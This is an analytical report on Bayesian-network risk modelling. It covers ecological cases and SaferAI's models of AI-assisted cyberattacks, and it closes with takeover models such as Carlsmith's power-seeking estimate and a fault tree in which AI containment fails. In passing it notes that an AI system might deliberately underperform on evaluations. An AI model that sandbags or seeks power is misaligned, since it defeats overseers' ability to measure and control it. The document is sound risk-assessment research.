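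The distinction matters for hidden causes. Rough seas come and go, so the 0.30 describes how often leaks reach the shore. Suppose instead that the five safeguards share a control system, which may have a permanent fault. Engineers think there is a 50 percent chance that the fault exists, and it would have the same effect as rough seas. The probability that the next leak reaches the shore is still 0.30. But over ten leaks, the chance that at least one reaches the shore is 97 percent if the hidden cause is rough seas and 50 percent if it is the possible fault. In the second case, one inspection of the control system would remove almost all the uncertainty about whether any of the ten leaks will reach the shore.

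Many hidden causes in AI risk are constant rather than changing from one occasion to the next. If a training method leaves AI systems willing to deceive people, it weakens every safeguard that relies on the systems' honesty each time that safeguard is used.

Neither kind of network represents uncertainty about its own arrows, so Sahlin and colleagues call for several networks. These can differ in their nodes and arrows, or only in the boundaries between states. Sahlin and colleagues also want assessors to report how strong the evidence for each structure is, including how well it did in validation and whether experts agree on it. They call this indirect uncertainty, and a probability doesn't convey it.

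### Six models of one herring stock

Herring in the central Baltic Sea were growing poorly and their total weight was falling, and people who knew the fishery disagreed about why. The disagreement mattered because the explanations can call for opposite policies. If the fish are thin because too many of them compete for food, more fishing might help, but if fishing is depleting the stock, more of it would make things worse.

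A European research project asked six people to build separate models of the herring stock. They were two Swedish researchers, an Estonian fisheries manager, a representative of a Finnish fishermen's organisation, a Polish commercial fisherman, and an Estonian member of parliament who represented an environmental group (Pastoors, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012, *Judgement and Knowledge in Fisheries involving Stakeholders*). In interviews of four to six hours, each person named the factors that affect the survival of herring eggs and the growth and death of the fish, and said how strong each effect was. None of the six saw another participant's model until the project's researchers had analysed them all.

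It is important to keep each expert's answers together when combining them. Suppose two experts assess the oil terminal's safeguards, and one thinks each fails with probability 0.9 while the other thinks 0.1. If a facilitator averages their answers to each question, as the IDEA protocol does, every safeguard gets 0.5 and the network gives a probability of 0.03. If the modeller instead runs the network separately with each expert's numbers and averages the results, the probability is 0.30. The experts' general optimism or pessimism acts as a hidden common cause, which averaging question by question removes. Any AI risk model that pools answers node by node will have the same problem if some experts are more pessimistic than others throughout.

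*Incorporating stakeholders' knowledge to stock assessment* (Mäntyniemi, Haapasaari and colleagues, 2013) merged the six herring models into a larger one. It weighted each person's views by how well they were supported by data from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises on catches. A companion paper, *Integrated age-structured length-based stock assessment model with uncertain process variances* (Mäntyniemi, Uusitalo and colleagues, 2013), also averaged over rival curves for how the number of young fish depends on the adult stock.

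The six people held clearly different views about what drives the stock. Pastoors and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people who disagree about causes can agree about management. This is encouraging, but weaker than showing that all six models led to the same catch limit. When the project ended, the method could affect official advice only if the ICES working group adopted it. Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka (2013), in *Involving stakeholders in building integrated fisheries models using Bayesian methods*, judged the averaging too complex for wider use with stakeholders without further development.

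One of the participants' objections was that the researchers had calibrated the models against past catch data, which might be wrong to an unknown extent. Pastoors and colleagues thought that some of the objections reflected a misunderstanding of Bayesian methods, but this one seems sound. Their report cites a review that found evidence of extensive underreporting of catches in the Baltic. If the data are biased, the model that best reproduces the bias gets the most weight.

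The official stock estimates are uncertain too. According to Stockholm University's *Adapt herring fisheries to scientific uncertainty*, estimates of how stocks and fishing mortality have developed can vary greatly from year to year, and this uncertainty isn't explained clearly in the scientific advice on catches.

### What model averaging can and can't do

Bayesian model averaging weights each structure's answer by the probability that the structure is right:

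P(outcome | data) = sum over structures of P(outcome | structure, data) × P(structure | data)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(structure | data) = P(data | structure) × P(structure) / P(data)

Here P(structure) is each structure's weight before seeing the data, and P(data) is the same for every structure, so it only makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the terminal's engineers initially give equal weight to the independent structure and the rough-seas structure. The averaged probability that all five safeguards fail is 0.16. Then a leak gets past all five, in conditions that nobody recorded. The probability of this was 0.031 under the independent structure and 0.295 under the rough-seas structure. The weight of the rough-seas structure therefore rises to 0.295 / (0.295 + 0.031) = 0.90, and the averaged probability that all five fail rises to 0.27. If the first three safeguards had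 failed and the other two had held, the weight of the rough-seas structure would have fallen to 0.11.

This works well because both structures make predictions about whole leaks and the engineers have seen one. If they had only tested the safeguards separately on different days, both structures would predict the same results, with each safeguard failing half the time. Ten thousand such tests would leave the weights at 50 percent each, and the averaged figure of 0.16 would reflect only the engineers' initial opinion. Even good field data may not strongly favour one real model over another. In *Comparison of Estuarine water quality models for total maximum daily load development*, a year of chlorophyll measurements did not clearly favour any of three models of the Neuse.

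A worse failure occurs when every candidate model omits the same cause. Suppose rough seas make the safeguards fail together, but the engineers compare two models that both treat failures as independent. One gives each safeguard a failure probability of 0.5, and the other gives it 0.6. After 100 leaks in which half of the individual safeguards failed, the data favour the first model by about 27,000 to 1. The averaged probability that all five safeguards fail therefore settles at 0.03, even though all five failed in about 30 of those leaks.

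More data would strengthen the wrong conclusion, because the weights compare the candidates only with one another and must add up to 1. Counting how often all five safeguards failed would reveal the mistake, so a team that averages models should also check whether the best one fits the data. If the final outcome has never happened, nobody can check the model against it, though it may be possible to check earlier steps.

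The herring models have a milder version of this problem. To make the averaging manageable, the researchers represented everyone's views with combinations of normal distributions, which made nonlinear relationships harder to include. The six people's models therefore shared a restriction that none of them chose, even though they could disagree about which causes matter.

### Learning the arrows from data

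A modeller can have an algorithm search for rival diagrams instead of asking experts for them. *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures* (Scutari, Graafland and Gutiérrez, 2018) describes three classes of algorithm. Constraint-based algorithms test which variables become independent once others are known. In the bay, for example, once we know the oxygen level, knowing the runoff doesn't help us predict fish deaths, so the algorithm would leave out a direct arrow from runoff to fish deaths. Score-based algorithms compare many diagrams and look for the one that best fits the data. Hybrid algorithms combine the two.

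Data can't always show which way an arrow should point. Suppose a team has records of only oxygen and fish kills. A network with an arrow from fish kills to low oxygen can match these records exactly, by giving kills a probability of 0.173 and low oxygen a probability of 0.79 when there is a kill. It makes the same forecasts from a measurement as the original network, whose arrow runs from oxygen to fish kills. But if a manager pumps air into the bay to keep oxygen adequate, the original network predicts that the risk of a kill falls to 0.05, while the reversed one predicts no change. Choosing between them requires an experiment or knowledge of how oxygen affects fish.

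Alameddine, Cha and Reckhow (2011), in *An evaluation of automated structure learning with Bayesian networks*, ran constraint-based algorithms on data from the upper Neuse estuary under different scenarios and then chose among the resulting networks. Rules and links supplied by experts made the networks' structures more plausible and the results less sensitive to the algorithm. Alameddine and colleagues recommended having experts fix the links they understand and leaving the algorithm to find the ones they know little or nothing about.

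The chosen network suggested that water temperature and river flow affected chlorophyll as they had before the nitrogen programme, but that the response to nutrients had changed. Any nitrogen target depends on how strongly algae respond to nitrogen, but this change alone doesn't show whether the 30 percent target should go up or down. The experts' views helped produce the network's structure, so its plausibility isn't independent evidence for those views.

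Other researchers have had success with less expert input. Ramazi, Kunegel-Lion and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting the full potential of Bayesian networks in predictive ecology*, learned both the arrows and the tables of a mountain pine beetle network from data. Its accuracy didn't fall when the less important inputs were missing, and fell only to 0.76 when one of the most important ones was. They argue that such networks can predict better than those built by hand. *Predicting ecosystem components in the Gulf of Mexico* compared networks with different structures and different numbers of hidden variables, which are nodes for unmeasured causes. Accuracy varied with the structure. The best network learned its probabilities from data and linked several parts of the ecosystem with human and natural pressures.

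A hidden variable could also correct the terminal's network, if the records covered whole leaks. The algorithm would detect that safeguards tend to fail together and could model this as the effect of an unmeasured cause, even if the records didn't identify that cause as the sea.

Beetle outbreaks provide far more cases than catastrophes do. Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?*, stress the value of causal knowledge when data are limited, and call for better ways of scoring how well a diagram fits a small sample. They also found that an algorithm's results on simulated data are a poor guide to how well it works on real data. An AI risk team should therefore be wary of an algorithm that has recovered the right arrows only from simulated data.

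### Acting without one agreed structure

When the data don't favor one structure over another, the simplest honest approach is to report each structure's result separately. For the terminal, that means reporting 0.03 if failures are independent and 0.30 if they share a cause. Sahlin and colleagues call such alternatives uncertainty scenarios, and recommend them when assessors can't list every possibility or don't want to assign probabilities to the ones they can list. The range from 0.03 to 0.30 covers only the structures that someone thought of, so the true risk could fall outside it.

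A credal network replaces each probability with an interval, which expresses doubt about a frequency in an aleatory network and the weakness of the evidence behind a belief in an epistemic one. As of 2020, Sahlin and colleagues knew of credal networks for ship collisions, fires in buildings and aircraft intruding into military areas, but none in environmental risk assessment. They were unsure whether the method had advantages over placing an ordinary network inside a second model of uncertainty.

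Putting intervals on the probabilities doesn't make up for a missing arrow. If each safeguard fails with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is between 0.01 and 0.08, well below 0.30. To cover the hidden cause, the modeller has to drop the assumption of independence. If we know only that each safeguard fails half the time, the probability that all five fail could be anywhere from 0, if at least one always holds, to 0.5, if they always fail together. That range is correct but too wide to help much with a decision.

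It may be easier to find an action that works under every structure. The table shows how many leaks would reach the shore for every 100 leaks that now occur.

| Action | If failures are independent | If rough seas are a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.1 | 29.5 |
| Add a sixth safeguard | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Load on calmer days, so that only a quarter of leaks happen in rough seas | 3.1 | 14.8 |
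| Prevent half of the leaks | 1.6 | 14.8 |

Preventing leaks does as well as the best alternative in both columns. It would also help if the common cause were something else, because no safeguard is needed when there is no leak. But it might cost much more than loading on calmer days, and then the terminal's operators would again need to know how likely each structure is.

Stockholm University applies similar reasoning to herring. For clearly depleted stocks such as the central Baltic herring, it recommends catch limits 50 percent below the level officially estimated to give the maximum sustainable yield. If the stock estimate is twice the true figure, halving the limit roughly corrects for the error, but if the estimate is right, the fishing industry gives up catches it could safely have taken.

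### Feedback and time

A missing arrow cannot be added to an ordinary Bayesian network if it would close a loop. *Bayesian challenges in integrated catchment modelling* lists this among the difficulties of using networks to manage river catchments. The usual remedy is to repeat the nodes for each month or year, which produces a dynamic network.

Suppose that in some bay, sediment without oxygen releases nutrients that feed more algae. The probability of low oxygen is 0.7 after a month of low oxygen and 0.2 after a month of adequate oxygen. If p is the long-run share of months with low oxygen, then

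p = 0.7 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.4. Stopping the runoff lowers both probabilities by 0.1. The probability of low oxygen falls from 0.40 to 0.30 in the first month and to 0.25 in the second, and eventually settles at 0.20. A model that covered only the first month would miss half of the benefit.

Feedback can also magnify errors. If the probability of low oxygen after a bad month is really 0.9 rather than 0.7, the long-run share of bad months without any action is 0.67 instead of 0.40. An expert who judged one month at a time might not realise how strongly the long-run share depends on this probability.

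Rachid and colleagues built a dynamic network for a coast where seawater is seeping into the groundwater. In 2020, Moe and colleagues considered it the most developed use of dynamic networks in water quality modelling. Its results suggested that population change would contribute more to future water shortages than climate change would, which is useful for planners deciding whether to manage demand.

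Repeating the network for each time period only partly solves the problem. If algae and oxygen affect each other within days, monthly copies still leave out the loop, and daily copies make the network thirty times as large. Adding last month's oxygen as a parent also doubles the size of a node's probability table if oxygen has two states. Modellers usually reuse the same tables in every period, which is a poor assumption when the process is changing, for example when attackers respond to better defences with new methods.

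The modeller must also decide which hidden causes persist from one period to the next. If a dynamic network for the oil terminal sampled the possible control-system fault anew for each leak, it would give a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten leaks reaches the shore, when the correct figure is 50 percent.

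## Networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

A cyberattack usually has to succeed at several steps in a row. As with the oil terminal's safeguards, a modeller has to decide how far the outcome of one step depends on another. The most developed models of this kind are the nine Bayesian networks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and researchers from other institutions. Murray and colleagues explained the method in a companion paper. Each network estimates how much one kind of attack costs its victims in a year, and how much that cost rises when the attackers use AI.

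### Nine scenarios and four factors

Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of the types of attacker, target and method they considered. The SaferAI team modelled nine scenarios, which range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. The others are theft of data for extortion, sale of access to other criminals, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against medium-sized and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

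The team chose nine realistic scenarios, mostly ones that had happened before, where they expected AI to help the attackers. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine is therefore weak evidence that it does so in the other 551.

Every scenario uses the same formula:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success depends on a chain of steps. The team took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, and kept only the categories where failure would stop the attack. Where a step could involve several techniques, the network specifies whether the attacker needs all of them, needs only one and can try them all, or must commit to one.

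These rules have no leak term, so an unlisted route has a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. Their printed formula for steps that are all required also seems to contain an error, since it gives a probability of 1 when none of the steps has happened. The cyber models avoid this error by multiplying the step probabilities.

### The ransomware baseline

The team published one baseline in full. It covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives the attackers no real help.

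| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60 percent |
| Running malicious code | 50 percent |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70 percent |
| Exploring the network | 85 percent |
| Moving to other machines | 65 percent |
| Collecting data | 90 percent |
| Keeping contact with the machines | 90 percent |
| Copying the data out | 85 percent |
| Encrypting the data | 80 percent |
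| All nine steps | 6.4 percent |

Ten such groups each make 200 attempts per year, and 128 of these 2,000 attempts succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only 30 percent of victims pay a ransom. The total annual loss is therefore about $102 million.

Some of these numbers are based on little evidence. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks using a larger gang's ransomware, and multiplied by a series of percentages. They estimated that 40 percent both steal and encrypt data, but other published figures for similar quantities ranged from 30 to 96 percent. Using 83 percent would raise the number of groups from ten to about 19 and double the annual loss.

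The number of attempts depends on what "affiliate" means. Records for two ransomware gangs suggested three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate. From this and other evidence, the team estimated three or four successes per person, or about 35 for a group of ten. But elsewhere the baseline treats a whole group as one affiliate. In that case, the records imply only three to six successes per group, while the finished model has about 13.

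The team's cross-check favours the higher figure. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the model predicts for these groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. With three to six successes per group, the total would be only $140 million to $280 million. But this check tests only the product of several factors, so an overestimate of the number of attempts could cancel out an underestimate of the success rate, and AI might change those two factors by very different amounts.

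### Benchmark scores as risk indicators

To connect the networks to real AI systems, the team needed a risk indicator, a measurement that gives evidence about a factor. They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. The experts supposed that a given task was the hardest an AI system could solve, then estimated the factor for attackers with full access to that system. Once they have done this for several tasks, anyone can enter a new system's score without consulting them again. This is a sensible way to keep a model usable when AI changes too quickly for a panel to meet about each new system.

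The method assumes that a system which solves one task can also solve all the easier ones. The best BountyBench result available in October 2025 already contradicted this. The team had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest with the help of a language model, and the system solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The team added these ranks to get 113 and, since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. It also had three tries at each task, while the experts had to imagine a system that succeeds more than nine times in ten. Their answers therefore describe a very different system from the one whose score went into the network.

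Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are also weak. The model ties the success of ransom demands to Cybench scores because the benchmark's cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt data. The team concedes that neither benchmark suits negotiation, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either.

The networks have two AI settings, one for the best systems of October 2025 and one, called saturation, for a system that can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of a slightly smaller set in 2025. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the saturation setting is probably now the more relevant one.

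In the networks, a system that barely solves the hardest benchmark task falls into the same state as a far more capable one, just as summers of 25.1 and 32 degrees both counted as "hot". To distinguish between such systems, the team would need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates.

### Nine experts and a simulated panel

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for medium-sized companies. It has ten factors that AI might change, with five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they answered the IDEA protocol's four-step question and gave a written reason. After an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, the experts answered everything again. Murray and colleagues estimate the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.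 Because so few of those approached took part, we can't rule out that people who expect AI to matter a great deal were more likely to accept.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same value for all five tasks.

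Some of the spread in the estimates reflected different views of how the crime works. Several experts thought the main barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate was not technical. For example, one large gang had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI does not lower. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware. This disagreement is about structure, but it appears in the network only as a wide range of numbers for one node.

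For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of a human panel, prompting it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

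The agreement on probabilities is only weakly reassuring, because the simulated experts saw the baseline values and a step that already succeeds 80 percent of the time has little room to rise. The disagreement on quantities matters more because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 percent lower, the annual loss would be 37 times smaller. In the full model, the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'.

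In four tests reported by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates tracked the difficulty of Cybench tasks, rose with AI capability, responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defenders, and closely matched those of one of two human groups. These results show that the estimates are fairly coherent, but not that they are right. The later work found lapses in coherence. For some factors, the simulated experts predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the question stated that the system could solve all the easier tasks too.

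One incident suggests that the human experts' larger quantities are not absurd, though nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The simulated experts expected few extra attempts per group, partly because more attacks bring more police attention. In the ransomware scenario, their most likely value was 250 attempts a year even at saturation, compared with a baseline of 200. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case, originally reported by Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month. In the baseline model, a skilled group of ten has about 13 successes a year. The case involved data extortion, which may be easier than the crime in the model, and companies tend to publicise their most striking cases. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with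 attempts rising by only a quarter.

### From estimates to annual losses

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the averaging error in the oil terminal example.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave the following annual losses:

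| AI setting | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million baseline does not show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The baseline figure comes from multiplying best guesses, and the most likely value of a product is not the product of the most likely values. For example, with the AI of October 2025, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 11 percent, while the simulation's most likely probability of success is 1.6 percent. The team therefore measures uplift by comparing the mean of each simulation with the mean of a simulated baseline.

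Fitting curves to the experts' ranges also adds some noise. The team did not re-estimate steps whose baseline probability was already at least 85 percent, including copying data out. Yet the most likely value for copying data out is 91 percent in both AI settings, and for exploring the network it is 81 percent. These shifts presumably come from the fitting. They are about as large as the increase from 65 to 70 percent that the simulated experts attributed to AI for moving between machines.

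The AI of October 2025 raised mean risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the one where an amateur diverts invoices. AI that saturated the benchmarks raised it further. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and there was little sign that ransomware groups would move on to larger companies. In the sabotage scenarios, benchmark-saturating AI led to a larger proportional increase in attackers for large electricity networks than for small ones, but successful attacks rose less for the large networks.

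### Why AI sometimes seemed to reduce risk

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 appeared to lower the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* offers two explanations. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also tended to replace a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the mean.

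The second effect can be surprisingly large. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The mean is (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract a few more attackers answers 11, with limits of 5 and 17. The new mean is (5 + 44 + 17) / 6 = 11, which is 19 percent lower even though the best guess rose by 10 percent. If the means of four quantities that the model multiplies together each fell by 19 percent, the estimated risk would fall by more than half.

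The reported reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders attackers. The same effect may have hidden part of the uplift in scenarios where the total rose. One remedy would be to ask how many times larger AI would make each factor, and apply that multiplier to the whole baseline distribution.

### Which factors matter most

The team applied Shapley values to the logarithm of risk to divide the change among the four factors. On that scale, a factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase, and the order in which the factors change doesn't matter. If AI multiplies attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the probability of success by 2 and damage by 1.1, the annual loss rises almost fourfold, and the shares are 29, 13, 50 and 7 percent.

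None of the four factors consistently had the largest share across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker never did. The five most influential categories of attack steps were getting in, running code, gaining permissions, moving between machines and the final disruption. Their influence varied a lot between scenarios, and some of these steps had negative shares in some scenarios.

The shares are easy to misread because their absolute values always add up to 100 percent, however small the total change. If one factor rises by 10 percent and another falls by 10 percent, each has a share of about 50 percent in absolute value, even though the total changes by only 1 percent. A defender choosing what to work on should therefore look at the size of the uplift before the shares.

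Borgonovo's delta index, the team's other sensitivity measure, was similar for all four factors, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place. However, the index reflects the width of the experts' ranges. In eight scenarios the experts were simulated, and they were less consistent than the human panel about how wide to make their ranges.

### Asking for the total instead

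An expert could estimate the annual loss in one step, and Murray and colleagues recognise that breaking the question down has drawbacks. Experts asked a broad question can draw on everything they know about how such attacks turn out, while a list of steps inevitably omits some routes. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, in which case the combined numbers describe no real attack.

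Whether the breakdown helps depends on how large the errors are and whether they are independent. Suppose a direct estimate of the loss is typically wrong by a factor of ten. Multiplying four separate estimates does better if the errors are independent and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of less than about 3.2. If all four err in the same direction, each has to be within a factor of about 1.8. Someone who overrates AI in general will probably overrate its effect on all four factors, so the stricter limit may often apply.

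Asking the nine experts for the total as well would have added only one question per capability setting. A large gap between their direct estimate and the total calculated from the breakdown would have shown that either the structure or the intuition was wrong. The breakdown did, however, show that nearly all of the tenfold disagreement between the two panels was about quantities, whereas totals alone would have shown only the size of the disagreement.

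### Setting a threshold

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. They reviewed the thresholds published by AI companies and found that many relied only on what a system can do. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, which two evaluators could easily interpret differently. Magic's is easier to test, since one of its criteria is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, and works back to the abilities they would require.

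The Berkeley approach combines benchmarks with other evidence, such as tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave and analyses of what criminals are already doing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with phishing, breaking general concerns about AI-written messages into measurable variables. They propose a method for developing thresholds rather than a definitive threshold. SaferAI's networks come closer to producing a number that a regulator could use, but they rely on a narrower range of evidence about AI systems.

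The ransomware results show how hard it would be to apply a numerical threshold. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at an expected loss of $1 billion a year. With the AI of October 2025, the 90 percent range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, which includes the limit. Whether the regulator acts then depends on how much confidence it requires, a choice officials also face with nitrogen in the Neuse. If it acts only when the most likely value exceeds the limit, it would do nothing, but it would step in if it has to be 95 percent certain that the risk is below the limit.

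### Worms and other rare losses

SaferAI's preference for familiar crimes leaves out some of the worst possibilities, including computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they are looking only about a year ahead. They also cite *Assessing the risk of AI-enabled computer worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper belongs to a line of work that estimates how much a hypothetical result, such as a benchmark score or the outcome of a trial comparing people with and without AI help, would raise the risk of a catastrophe. Making these estimates before anyone has run the test could help researchers decide which tests are worth paying for.

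SaferAI's formula isn't well suited to worms. Suppose one group releases one worm a year, with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected annual loss is $100 million, about the same as in the ransomware baseline. But ransomware causes losses every year, while the worm would cause none in 99 years out of 100. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, so a government can't use them to work out how likely a disastrous year is. SaferAI recognises that its approach may handle extreme losses badly and suggests modelling them separately.

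Multipliers also don't work for attacks that nobody carries out today, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly, with no historical rate to start from.

### How the models compare with ecological practice

SaferAI kept its probability tables small. Because failure at any step ends the attack, experts need to consider only the case in which the earlier steps succeeded, at the baseline and at five levels of AI capability. If an attack could continue after a failed step, the table for the last of the nine ransomware steps would have 1,536 rows, because that step would have eight two-state parents and a six-state benchmark node. The team also avoided making a factor depend on both benchmarks at once, because that would have raised the number of estimates per expert from 50 to 250.

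These simplifications can make the model underestimate risk. In the ransomware baseline, a fifth of the attacks that succeed in copying data out then fail at the encryption step, and the model counts them as harmless. But criminals can demand money for stolen data alone, and according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one well-known gang increasingly does. Skipping the four steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time could also leave out a large effect of AI. Making any one of them certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate by at most 18 percent, but making all four certain would raise it by 71 percent.

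The weakest point is that each scenario has only one structure, with no node for the strength of the victim's defences. Suppose the first three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 at the half of companies that are poorly defended, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 at the other half. The averages are still the baseline's 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, but the probability of passing all three steps is 0.31 instead of 0.21, which would raise the annual loss from $102 million to about $150 million. An expert who treats success at one step as a sign of weak defences would allow for this, but much of the baseline comes from general statistics about companies. Murray and colleagues note that a shared parent node could represent common causes such as weak defences, and say they left out the more advanced methods for simplicity.

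The networks also hold the defenders' behaviour fixed and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that benchmark scores are accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, every factor will be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other input in a model that included it.

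No one has yet tested the predicted uplift against events, so these are alpha models under the 2006 ecological guidelines. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before trials of AI help for attackers, and to look for the predicted effects in security companies' data. They expect one of their ransomware models to predict a rise in attacks per group that is large enough to detect. The simulated experts' predicted rise from 200 to 250 attempts may be too small, because ransomware activity already varies widely from year to year. In the sources behind the baseline, the number of active ransomware gangs rose by 40 percent in one year, and the average ransom payment halved in another. The larger effects predicted by the human experts should be easier to detect, if those experts are right.

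The work is otherwise better than typical ecological models. Nine people estimated the main scenario, whereas one person filled in the first polar bear network. The team gave its reasons and sources for every number in the published baseline, so outsiders can find the ambiguity about affiliates. It also advises against using the exact results for decisions.

Their most original check was to plant errors in a baseline before sending it to one of the cybersecurity reviewers. They falsified three of its twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. A test with one reviewer and three false numbers can't show how small an error would have to be to go unnoticed, but it takes almost no effort to repeat, and ecologists who rely on expert review could use it too.

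## Probability models of losing control of AI

SaferAI was able to base its ransomware model on crimes that already happen. But no AI system has ever taken lasting power from humanity, so almost every number in a model of that catastrophe is someone's judgement.

### Six steps to 5 percent

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research. Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

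| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
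| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. The note announcing this gives no new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which of them changed.

Carlsmith never presented the 5 percent as precise. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. Moderate disagreement about each step is enough to produce that range, since six steps at 46 percent each multiply to 1 percent and six at 86 percent each multiply to 40 percent.

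To check whether the number of steps affected the result, Carlsmith also compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The shorter version drops the condition about incentives, so it covers more cases and its probability should be at least as high as the longer version's. It is slightly lower, but the gap is small enough to be rounding. Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and tried to make them consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter.

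### Maps without numbers

Other researchers drew the structure first and left the probabilities for later. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Their accident is an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

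- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research.

Unlike a single chain, their diagram can show several ways for a condition to come about, as well as decisions that affect more than one condition. Enhancing human abilities, for example, might help people keep up with AI, but enhanced people might also build a dangerous AI. A modeller who attached this option to only one step would miss the conflict.

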